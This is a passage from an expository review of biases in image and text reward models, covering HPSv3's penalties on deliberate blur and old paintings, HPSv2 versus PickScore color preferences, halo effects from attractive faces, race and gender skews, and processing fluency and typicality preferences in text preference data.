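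Lim and Gandelsman found a similar conflict over color. Their prompt described a White House hallway in the style of a 1960s black-and-white documentary. HPSv3 gave a color picture a higher score than a black-and-white one, 10.953 to 9.276, even though the color picture failed an explicit instruction. The two pictures also differ in other respects, so this single example can't isolate the effect of color.

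### Photographs and paintings

Generated pictures often look polished even when the prompt asks for flaws, so Guo and colleagues repeated their test with real photographs. They used AI models to search AVA, a collection from photography websites, for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and other unconventional qualities, and kept 2,928. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that included the style and another that described only the content. A generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that included the style.

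HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and extreme exposure, and 13.2 for the worn look of old film and similar effects. The generator creates a new scene for each picture, so composition and subject also vary within a pair. Even so, HPSv3 seems more likely to treat deliberate departures from a clean image as defects than to mark down photographs in general, because it scored ordinary photographs above generated pictures in 58% of Fang and colleagues' comparisons.

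Paintings scored little better. Guo and colleagues had an AI model caption about 10,000 of them and found an average HPSv3 score of 5.86. That would put human art tenth of 12 on the August 2025 HPSv3 leaderboard, below most modern image generators, though the comparison is rough because the generators worked from different prompts. If HPSv3 were read as a measure of artistic quality, this ranking would imply that most image generators outperform the painters. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while typical AI pictures made to look attractive get 10 to 15. Bad captions don't explain the low scores, because BLIP gave the paintings and their captions an average match of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when Guo and colleagues shuffled the captions.

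### Scorers that never see a prompt

Developers also use aesthetic scorers, which rate a picture without considering any prompt. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses a picture's CLIP representation to estimate how highly people would rate it. Developers mainly use it to choose training images, so its biases can affect a generator before any reward model is used.

*The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) reports an audit of this scorer on some 330,000 artworks. The scorer gave its highest ratings to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. The audit also covered about 1.2 billion images that LAION had selected with the scorer. The selection disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and disproportionately dropped those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

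Krea, an image-generator company, came to a similar view while developing its FLUX.1 Krea model. In a 2025 post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), its team describes the LAION scorer as highly biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The team thinks such scorers are useful for removing bad pictures, but that using them to find good ones builds these preferences into the generator. Lee, Millon and colleagues add in the later *Krea 2 Technical Report* that automatic filters may reject a picture as low quality even when its blur is a deliberate artistic choice. For Krea 2, they used quality scores only to discard extremely poor images. Krea has a commercial reason to criticize the standard scorers, since it sells its models partly on their distinctive look. But the independent audit also found that the LAION scorer favors pictures of women.

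### HPSv2 and PickScore pull in different directions

The LAION scorer's bonus for soft textures doesn't fit well with the idea that all these models reward the same polished look. Research on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture, shows a sharper contrast. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had two inpainting generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, produce 16 versions of each missing area. A reward model picked the best and worst versions, and the researchers trained the generator to move toward the best and away from the worst. They repeated this with different reward models and compared the trained generators' pictures.

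Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while training with PickScore led to dim, simple and muted ones. In the follow-up *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate the results for brightness, composition and color. BrushNet's color rating was 81.3 after training with HPSv2 and 70.6 with PickScore. The difference for FLUX.1 Fill was in the same direction but tiny, at 71.0 against 69.8. A second AI judge, Qwen3-VL, also rated the HPSv2 versions higher on all three qualities, with smaller gaps on BrushNet.

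Yuan and colleagues call these tastes opposite, but their ratings don't cover pictures the generators made before this training. Training with PickScore may have made the pictures more muted than before, or only less vivid than training with HPSv2 did. Their tuned settings for BrushNet also used a learning rate 100 times higher for HPSv2 than for PickScore. If those settings produced the rated pictures, BrushNet may have changed more with HPSv2 partly because of the higher learning rate.

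The generator also affects which reward model gives better results. BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, and training with HPSv2 made them harshly bright and unnaturally colored. GPT-4's overall rating for BrushNet on the main benchmark was 82.7 after training with PickScore and 79.9 with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and its rating was slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2).

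To find out where the difference came from, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each model's training data and had GPT-4 rate the winning and losing images. In HPD v2, the data behind HPSv2, winners scored 4.1 points higher than losers for color, 3.6 for composition and 1.4 for brightness. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, the differences were −0.2, 0.2 and 0.0. HPD v2's annotators consistently chose the more colorful picture, while Pick-a-Pic's showed almost no such tendency. This explains HPSv2's bonus for vividness well, but it explains a PickScore preference for muted pictures less well, because near-equal ratings suggest that annotators were indifferent to vividness rather than that they disliked it.

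A general human liking for vivid color doesn't easily explain why two reward models trained on human choices differ in how much they reward it. The annotators' instructions may account for part of the difference, since someone who has just asked for a foggy graveyard has a good reason to choose a gray picture, while a contractor ranking pictures by general appeal does not. The pictures being compared may also matter. GPT-4 rated the losers in HPD v2 at 38.3 for color and the winners at 42.3, while winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic both averaged about 44. If people like added color up to a point and then like it less, extra color should help most among dull pictures and make little difference among colorful ones. People with the same taste could then produce different patterns in the two datasets.

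The inverted U might also explain how PickScore could favor vivid photographs in the saturation test and plainer pictures from BrushNet. An ordinary photograph can gain color before it reaches the peak, while BrushNet's pictures may already be past it. Checking this would require finding the saturation level at which PickScore's scores start to fall, if they do.

These stylistic differences may decide fewer comparisons than the contrast suggests. When Yuan and colleagues had volunteers choose one from each of 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, HPSv2 agreed with their choices 82% of the time and PickScore 80%.

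## Do attractive faces make an image look better made?

Unlike vividness, attractiveness is a property of the person in the picture, and a generator can draw a plain face as accurately as a beautiful one. Annotators who rank the beautiful face higher when asked about image quality are showing what psychologists call the halo effect, the tendency to credit someone or something attractive with unrelated good qualities.

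### From people to their work

In *What is beautiful is good*, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) found that participants expected attractive strangers to have more desirable personalities and to be more successful in most areas of life, as Dion (1990) recounts in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*.

Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, tested the effect by changing each person's looks instead of comparing different people. They applied a beauty filter that reshapes features and smooths skin to photographs of 462 people, then had 2,748 participants rate ten pictures each. Nobody saw the same person with and without the filter. The filter typically raised a face's attractiveness by one point on a seven-point scale, and it made no face less attractive. Participants also rated the filtered faces as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable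 and happy. But among the filtered faces, attractiveness predicted the other ratings less well, especially intelligence. A halo may therefore matter less when both faces in a comparison are very attractive.

These participants were judging strangers from only a face, so they may have relied on a general belief that attractive people have nice qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguish this weak form of the effect from a strong form, in which a general impression changes judgments that people have enough information to make independently. For an attractive face to make an image look better made, the strong form would have to apply, since annotators can see the image itself.

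The closest precedent that Nisbett and Wilson describe is an experiment by Landy and Sigall. Male students rated an essay much higher when they thought its writer was an attractive woman than when they thought she was unattractive, especially if the essay was poor.

In their own experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another group watched with the sound off and rated his looks about the same in both. Most of the students who were asked denied that liking or disliking him had affected their ratings. Annotators may be equally unaware of a halo effect, which would make it hard to ignore when asked.

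### Do attractive faces look more real?

An annotator judging fidelity has to decide how much a face looks like a real photograph. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) tested whether attractiveness affects that decision. Their 145 participants saw 109 faces for half a second each and rated them for attractiveness. The researchers then told participants that about half the faces were AI-generated, showed them all the faces again and asked which were real. Every face was real, but participants on average judged 44% of them fake.

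The analysis covered faces of the sex each participant was attracted to. Men were more likely to judge a face real the more attractive they found it. Women judged the most and least attractive faces real more often than those in between. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation in judgments.

Other research suggests the opposite. PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes an experiment in which 610 people rated human and AI faces on 14 attributes. Attractive, symmetrical and smooth-skinned faces were less likely to pass as human.

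The different sets of faces may explain the conflict. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than human ones. If that is generally true, attractiveness is a reasonable clue that a face is artificial when the set contains both kinds, but not in Makowski's set, which contained only real faces. Either way, annotators who compare images for a reward model usually know that a generator made them all, so they have to judge which is better rather than which is real.

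### Ranking faces by quality

Mannering and colleagues used a task closer to the annotators'. Each of their 47 participants ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, believing that AI had generated all of them. In each set, two faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two came from a generator. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterward, all participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

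The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. For each participant, the researchers averaged the gaps in attractiveness ratings between the face in the higher-ranked photograph and the other face. If the first was rated 70 and the second 55, the gap was +15. The averages tended to be positive under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetics), whereas they should have clustered around zero if attractiveness had no connection with the rankings.

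The fidelity result matters more than the aesthetic one, because participants who ranked attractive faces higher by aesthetic preference were arguably following instructions. Even the fidelity instruction was not entirely clear, since "quality" could mean almost anything good about a picture.

The gap was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), which suggests that the wording can reduce the bias without removing it. This result is less secure than the other two because the test covered only a difference in the predicted direction and compared two fairly small groups of people. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

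A more serious problem is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study found the same man better looking when they liked him. Similarly, a participant here might have ranked a photograph first for its lighting, then rated the face as more attractive because they had judged the photograph the best. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Collecting attractiveness ratings from people who had never ranked the images would have avoided it.

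Attractive people may also have better photographs. The researchers checked that none of the real photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but a sharp portrait can still have poor lighting or an awkward pose. Attractiveness ratings also depend on more than a person's features. According to *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness*, happy faces are rated about 6 points higher than neutral ones and disgusted faces about 12 points lower, with an average rating of about 37. A flattering portrait could therefore raise both the rating of the face and the rank of the photograph. That would still be a bias toward attractive-looking subjects if the photograph ranked higher because of a smile, but not if it ranked higher because of better lighting.

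### A simulated leaderboard

Leaderboards such as LMArena show users images from two generators, ask which they prefer and turn the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's lead in points. A lead of 100 points gives A a 64% chance of winning.

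To see how much attractiveness could affect such a ranking, Mannering and colleagues formed two teams of faces from their study. One team had the less attractive real photograph from each set of four, and the other had the more attractive generated face. Participants' rankings decided each match, and the researchers ran the tournament 10,000 times with the matches in random order. They then repeated this with the more attractive real photographs against the less attractive generated faces.

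| Participants ranked by | Attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity or quality | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | Generated faces lead by 131 | Real faces lead by 24 |
| Both groups combined | Generated faces lead by 124 | Real faces lead by 12 |

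A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of the time, and a lead of 12 about 52%. In the first pairing, the generated faces were 33.8 points more attractive on average, while in the second, the real faces were only 9.8 points more attractive, so we would expect a smaller lead. When the researchers repeated the simulation for a range of gaps, the ratings of the real faces generally rose with their relative attractiveness.

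If the faces were equally attractive, the generated ones would lead by about 19 points, according to a rough estimate from a straight line through the two combined results. Participants therefore apparently saw no advantage in the real photographs. Other evidence suggests that real faces do look more real. An AI detector scored the generated faces as more suspicious in 87 of the study's 100 sets, though it may respond to traces that people can't see. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), people judged real faces "real" more often than faces from diffusion models. The simulation is good evidence that attractiveness can decide between pictures that look about equally well made, but weaker evidence that people would overlook obvious flaws because a face is attractive.

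The simulation also uses the participants' own attractiveness ratings to choose the teams, so the 124-point lead is too large if ranking a face highly made participants rate it as more attractive. And leaderboard users ask for many things besides faces. If pairings like the first one made up a tenth of all comparisons and the rest were evenly matched, the lead would shrink to about 12 points. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as a measurement of how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

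### Editing forty facial attributes

Tests of reward models can avoid the problem of ranking first and rating later, because the attractiveness labels can come from people who never ranked the images. CelebA-HQ has labels for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". Mannering and colleagues took 100 of its photographs and used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They made four edits of random strength for each attribute in each photograph, which produced 16,000 images. They then scored every image with each reward model, using the caption "a photo of a face", and calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of the edits.

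They also tested two scorers as controls, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, neither of which was trained on comparisons between generated images.

| Scorer | Correlation between score and "attractive" edit | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, about level with pointy nose |
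| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP (control) | No stronger than 0.27 | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION predictor (control) | No stronger than 0.31 | Blond hair (0.37) |

CLIP is the more useful control because PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all started from versions of it. Attractiveness was not among CLIP's five strongest correlations, but it was the strongest for all three reward models, so they most likely learned this preference from training on human choices. The LAION predictor is a less suitable control because it is meant to predict people's ratings. If raters everywhere favored attractive faces, it should have learned the same preference. ImageReward's correlation of 0.30 is no higher than the upper limit on the LAION predictor's, so its bias could be about as small as a control's.

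A reward model trained on human choices could prefer attractive faces even if its annotators did not. Suppose the generators that made the fewest mistakes also made the prettiest faces. Annotators who cared only about mistakes would then choose many pretty faces, and the model could learn to reward prettiness as a sign of good work. The ranking study has flaws, but it is important because it suggests that people favor attractive faces even when there are no such mistakes to avoid.

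"Attractive" also sums up many of the other attributes. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55), and HPSv2.1 strongly penalized "chubby" (−0.58). A model with several of these narrower preferences would probably correlate most strongly with the attribute that combines them, even if attractiveness had no separate effect on its scores. Mannering and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the editing network changed other things, such as image quality.

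They also tested unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because the other reward models had been trained only on generated images. Its score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

They also used LASSO, a type of regression that drops weaker predictors one by one as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attributes, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. But attractive people in these photographs may again have had better lighting and more skilled photographers. The edited images mostly avoid that problem because they start from the same portraits, but they are subject to the editing network's side effects, which don't affect the unedited photographs. Because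 the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that HPSv3 rewards attractiveness.

The bias also depends on the caption. With "a photo of a face", a reward model has little to score except the look of the picture. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each image, the correlations generally weakened but did not disappear, except for ImageReward, whose bias vanished. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its annotators' instructions emphasized fidelity. This fits the difference between the two instructions in their ranking study, but ImageReward also starts from a different network, BLIP, which wasn't among the controls.

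The link is weaker still in more ordinary use. Mannering and colleagues had five generators make 50,000 pictures from detailed descriptions of faces, then scored each picture against its description with the four more biased reward models. Before any statistical correction, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. This time the attractiveness ratings came from a network trained to predict them, and its errors probably lowered the correlations somewhat. Even so, a figure such as 0.68, which describes a model's response to one deliberate change in an otherwise similar picture, greatly overstates how much attractiveness affects scores in general.

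### Race and gender

Scores for faces also vary with race and gender. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited several reward models using matched pictures of people who differ mainly in these respects. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest", so the scores don't simply reflect a link between White faces and good qualities. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, did show such a link, ranking pictures of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

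The halo effect doesn't explain these rankings well. Gulati and colleagues found no significant difference in attractiveness ratings between ethnic groups. Their raters found women more attractive than men, but HPS and ImageReward scored White men above White women. ImageReward also has the weakest attractiveness bias of the five main models, yet one of the clearest racial preferences.

Prompts that named a job produced the largest differences between men and women. The models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the United States, but the pattern leaned toward men, who also scored higher for many jobs in which women are the majority. The gaps were smaller in pictures that included a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that the models rely more on gender when they have few other clues about a person's job. The models could have learned these associations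 from the captioned web images used to train their starting networks, without any influence from annotators.

Abdel Magid and colleagues note that their matched pictures can also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking and fishing. On these pictures, HPSv2.0 favored Middle Eastern people, HPSv2.1 favored Latino people and PickScore favored East Asian people, each by only a few percentage points. HPSv2.0 gave White people slightly less than an equal share of its preference. The two audits found that different groups benefit, so a ranking from either one may not apply to other kinds of pictures.

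The evidence on gender is easier to trace to the training data. Cai and colleagues looked at annotators' choices between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same activity. Annotators favored men for 18 of 26 activities in HPD v2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

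The reward models' gender skews match those in their training data. CLIP scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men. After training on HPD v2, HPSv2.0 scored men higher by 0.60, while PickScore scored women higher by 0.12, only slightly more than CLIP did. HPSv2.1, which was trained on a later, unreleased dataset, scored women higher by 0.10. Both HPS versions started from CLIP, so the reversal most likely comes from differences in the preference data they were trained on. If a developer optimizes an image generator for one of these scores, the direction of the skew can also affect whether men or women appear in its images.

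## Why do people prefer what is easy to process, and does this shape text reward models?

Processing fluency, the felt ease of perceiving or understanding something, could explain some of what people like in text as well as in pictures. In 2004 the psychologists Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that this ease feels good and that people attribute the feeling to whatever they are looking at. If annotators do this when they compare answers, they will favor the ones that are easy to read, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favor them too.

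### Crediting the feeling to the object

The theory grew out of research on memory. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) recount in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* that people process a picture or word faster if they have seen it before, if it has strong contrast or if it stays in view longer. The extra ease can make something new seem familiar or a statement seem true. Participants judged simple statements as more true when researchers repeated them or showed them in higher contrast.

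The same changes affect how much people like things. People tend to prefer simple pictures that are clearer, have more contrast or stay on the screen longer, and names that are easier to pronounce. They also come to like paintings, words, faces and brand names they have seen repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. According to fluency theory, people like these things because they are easy to process, and ease is pleasant because it usually means something is familiar and perception is going well.

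Clear and blurred pictures differ in more than how easy they feel to process, so these results don't prove that the feeling of ease causes the preference. Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015), in *Do I really feel it?*, changed the feeling without changing the pictures. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that the equipment measured how easily they had processed each drawing. After each drawing disappeared, participants saw a curve that supposedly showed this measurement, but the equipment recorded nothing and a computer picked the curve at random. The analysis covered 55 participants who believed the story. On a seven-point scale, their average liking was 3.92 for drawings followed by a curve indicating easy processing and 3.72 for those followed by one indicating difficulty. Because the curve appeared after the drawing had gone, it could not have affected how easily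 people saw the drawing.

People might give higher ratings simply because they saw a line go up, so Forster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a falling curve as the sign of easy processing. Drawings with "easy" feedback still got higher ratings, but by only about 0.1 points. These results support the idea that people attribute ease to the object, but don't show whether ease is pleasant in itself. In another theory, ease amplifies whatever reaction people already have, so easy reading would help a good answer and hurt a bad one.

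### Ease counts more in comparison

In *Everything's Relative?*, Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015) tested whether people like an easy picture for its own sake or only when they have seen harder ones. Their 97 participants rated line drawings of everyday objects, such as a dog or an anchor, which appeared for between 100 and 400 milliseconds. Some drawings were clear and others had visual noise over them. In the first experiment, each person saw only clear drawings or only noisy ones. In the second, everyone saw both. These are the average ratings across all exposure times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

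| Experiment | Felt ease, noisy | Felt ease, clear | Liking, noisy | Liking, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one kind (64 people) | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Each person saw both kinds (33 people) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Clear drawings felt easier in both experiments, but people liked them more only when they had noisy drawings to compare them with. Longer exposure raised liking in both experiments, by about 0.2 points between the shortest and longest times. However, every participant saw all four exposure times, so they could always compare shorter exposures with longer ones.

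Comparing separate groups is less sensitive than comparing ratings from the same person, because some people rate everything highly. But with 32 people in each group, a full-point difference like the one in the second experiment would have been easy to detect. A difference of 0.2 points could have been missed, so ease may still have a small effect on liking when people have nothing to compare.

Annotators who see two answers side by side can compare them directly. Annotators who rate one answer at a time may also show the effect, since the participants in this experiment saw the drawings one at a time and compared each with those before it. Forster and colleagues cite a similar result for judgments of truth, which ease affected most when a statement was easier or harder to process than the previous one. For text, the effect on judgments of truth may matter more than the effect on liking,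 because annotators are often supposed to judge correctness. Someone who doesn't check the facts may assume that a smoothly written answer is accurate.

### When people like difficulty

People often prefer other art to the simplest, so ease of processing can't be all that matters. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, tested one explanation. They showed 424 participants nine abstract pictures that people in an earlier survey had found easy, moderately easy or hard to process. Some participants gave a gut reaction, while others first had to think of a title for each picture. Half the participants rated how pleasing the pictures were, and the other half rated how interesting they were. Easy pictures gave more pleasure, and hard pictures became interesting when thinking about them made them easier to process.

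In a second experiment, Graf and Landwehr used pictures of bikes, chairs and lamps. Typical chairs and lamps were attractive because they were pleasing, especially to people who judged quickly. Unusual designs could be more attractive because they were interesting, but only when people took time to think. Overall, pleasure affected attractiveness more than interest did.

The evidence on complexity is mixed. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people's liking fell as complexity increased, others in which it rose, and others in which it peaked at moderate complexity. One experiment it describes may explain why the results differ. People rated complex abstract art as more beautiful than simple art, but only if they could readily find meaning in it.

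How easy something feels to process also depends on the task. In an example from Yoo and colleagues, people who only have to detect faces find an androgynous face easy to process and like it, while people who have to sort faces into male and female find it difficult and dislike it. People's goals matter too, since someone looking at a puzzling painting may enjoy being puzzled.

Annotators are likely to favor easy-to-read answers most when they work quickly and go by their first impression. An annotator who has to verify a legal argument may find a breezy summary harder to use than a dense answer that cites each rule. Fluency theory can explain both cases, but this makes it harder to test, because almost any preference would fit some combination of ease, interest and goals.

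### Typical text and the estimate of α

Research on reward models has concentrated on one possible source of ease, typicality, which means how expected a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favor typical text, and they cite fluency and the mere-exposure effect among the reasons. They measure typicality with a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on human preferences. In simplified notation, their formula for the reward is

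r = u + α × log(p) + noise

Here u is how useful the answer really is, and p is the probability the base model assigns to the whole answer given the prompt. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out between two answers to the same prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed a dataset that rates usefulness separately from overall quality. They chose one that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *HelpSteer*. About 200 annotators in the United States rated some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer independently instead of choosing between answers. Zhang and colleagues took the correctness rating as u and the helpfulness rating as the reward. They then found 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same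 prompt and the same correctness rating, and tested whether typicality predicted which answer was rated more helpful:

P(A rated more helpful than B) = σ(α × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with typicality as the only difference between the answers. Each ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. If the tokens in answer A are on average 1.65 times as probable as those in answer B, the difference in ℓ is 0.5, and an α of 0.57 gives A a 57% chance of the higher rating. In these pairs, a typicality lead of one standard deviation corresponds to about a 59% chance. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

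They also checked four other datasets, most of which lack separate correctness ratings. For these, they counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the winning answer than to the losing one. They used 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five base models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Winner was more probable (range over five base models) |
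|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 58.8% to 61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the excess over the 50% expected by chance as 4 to 12 points, but the lowest figure for TL;DR is only 1.6 points above chance, which is within the margin of error. The pairs are also not matched for quality, so typical answers may have won because they were better. The judge in UltraFeedback was GPT-4, which favored probable answers about as often as HelpSteer2's human annotators did. GPT-4 may have learned this preference from human choices in its training, but its result shows that a judge can favor typical text without anything like a human annotator's feeling of ease.

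### Typical or just clear?

The estimate from HelpSteer is stronger evidence because it compares answers with equal correctness ratings. Wang and colleagues define correctness broadly: an answer has to be free of errors and cover everything the prompt asks for, and an irrelevant answer gets 0. Matching on this rating therefore removes many differences in quality, though two answers rated 3 can still differ in completeness or relevance.

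Differences in clarity remain, because they come under the separate coherence rating. Wang and colleagues use a base model's perplexity as an automatic measure of coherence. Perplexity is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-probability that Zhang and colleagues use to measure typicality, so the same quantity is used to measure both clarity and typicality. If annotators rated clear answers as more helpful, as they should, α would be positive even if they had no preference for familiar text.

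However, the ratings suggest that clarity is not the whole explanation. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness and alone accounts for 72.7% of its variation. Adding the other three ratings, including coherence, raises this only to 73.0%, so coherence adds almost nothing once correctness is known. But coherence averaged 3.3 out of 4, and such a coarse scale may have missed differences among answers that were mostly clear. Matching the pairs on coherence as well would be a simple check, since HelpSteer already contains the ratings.

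Length could also inflate α, because the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted has no term for it. The opening words of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so a short answer tends to have a lower average probability than a long one. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that this made a one-word story, "Silence", look extremely unpredictable. Showing the base model the prompt first reduces the problem, but later words are still easier to predict because they have more context. HelpSteer's annotators also rated wordier answers as somewhat more helpful, with a correlation of 0.26.

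*HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset, would allow a stricter test. Its helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity. Correctness therefore accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness, so typicality or any other feature of style can account for less of it. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 only for their simpler count, although it has the ratings needed for matched pairs.

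α could also be too low because easy statements seem truer, so annotators may have given typical answers higher correctness ratings than they deserved. If so, the typical answer in a matched pair would often be the less accurate one, and matching would hide part of the bias toward typical answers. Correctness ratings from experts who had checked the facts would avoid this.

The theory and the fit also use different quantities. The first formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, while the fit uses the average per token. For a 100-token answer, the sum is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the sum. The two measures can also rank the same two answers in opposite orders. A 100-token answer that averages −1.0 per token totals −100, while a 200-token answer that averages −0.9 totals −180, so the longer answer is more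 typical per token but far less probable as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues then use the whole-answer formula to explain why trained generators concentrate on a few typical answers. Their fit supports a preference for text that is predictable word by word, but the values 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in that formula.

### Probability and ease of reading

Even if annotators prefer probable text, they may not prefer it because it is easy to read. Researchers can measure reading effort by tracking how long people's eyes rest on each word. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 short passages to compare the average time on each word with several measures of how predictable the word was. Two very simple measures, how common the word is and how often it follows the word before it,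 generally matched reading times best.

Language models matched reading times best early in training, when their predictions were closest to these simple frequencies. The match worsened as the models got better at predicting text. One proposed reason, summarized in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), is that large models learn associations for rare words that human readers don't have. For example, Llama 3.1 405B may easily predict a technical term that slows an annotator down.

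If ease of reading explained the preference for typical text, we would expect smaller base models to predict annotators' choices better than larger ones. In the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues counted, the larger models predicted them better. On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the winning answer the higher probability in 56.8% of pairs, and the 70-billion one did so in 58.8%. For the two Gemma models, the figure rose from 56.8% to 58.1% with size. These differences are small, and reading times mostly reflect the effort of getting through the words, not of following an argument. But larger models also capture more of what accurate and well-organized text looks like, so quality explains the pattern better than ease does.

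The formula also wrongly implies that reward keeps rising with typicality. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences that ranged from improbable to highly probable. Their ratings generally rose with probability but fell for the most probable sentences. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) likewise reports that good text tends to be about as surprising as text sampled from the model is on average, rather than as predictable as possible. As with chroma, people apparently like more typicality only up to a point. The value of α may therefore depend on the answers in a dataset, and it could be negative where most of them are already bland.

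The preference for easy text may also depend on the annotators. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) describes tests of a reward model trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing. In about a third of the tests on human writing, the model gave its highest scores to text about two standard deviations more unpredictable than average. People who read fiction professionally may have seen the usual phrases too often to enjoy them, or may care more about whether text is interesting than whether it is easy to read. A reward model trained on their preferences won't necessarily favor typical text.

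### Frequent words

Most of this evidence concerns annotators' choices, which a reward model might not fully learn. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of computer code. They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and checked whether more frequent English words got higher scores.

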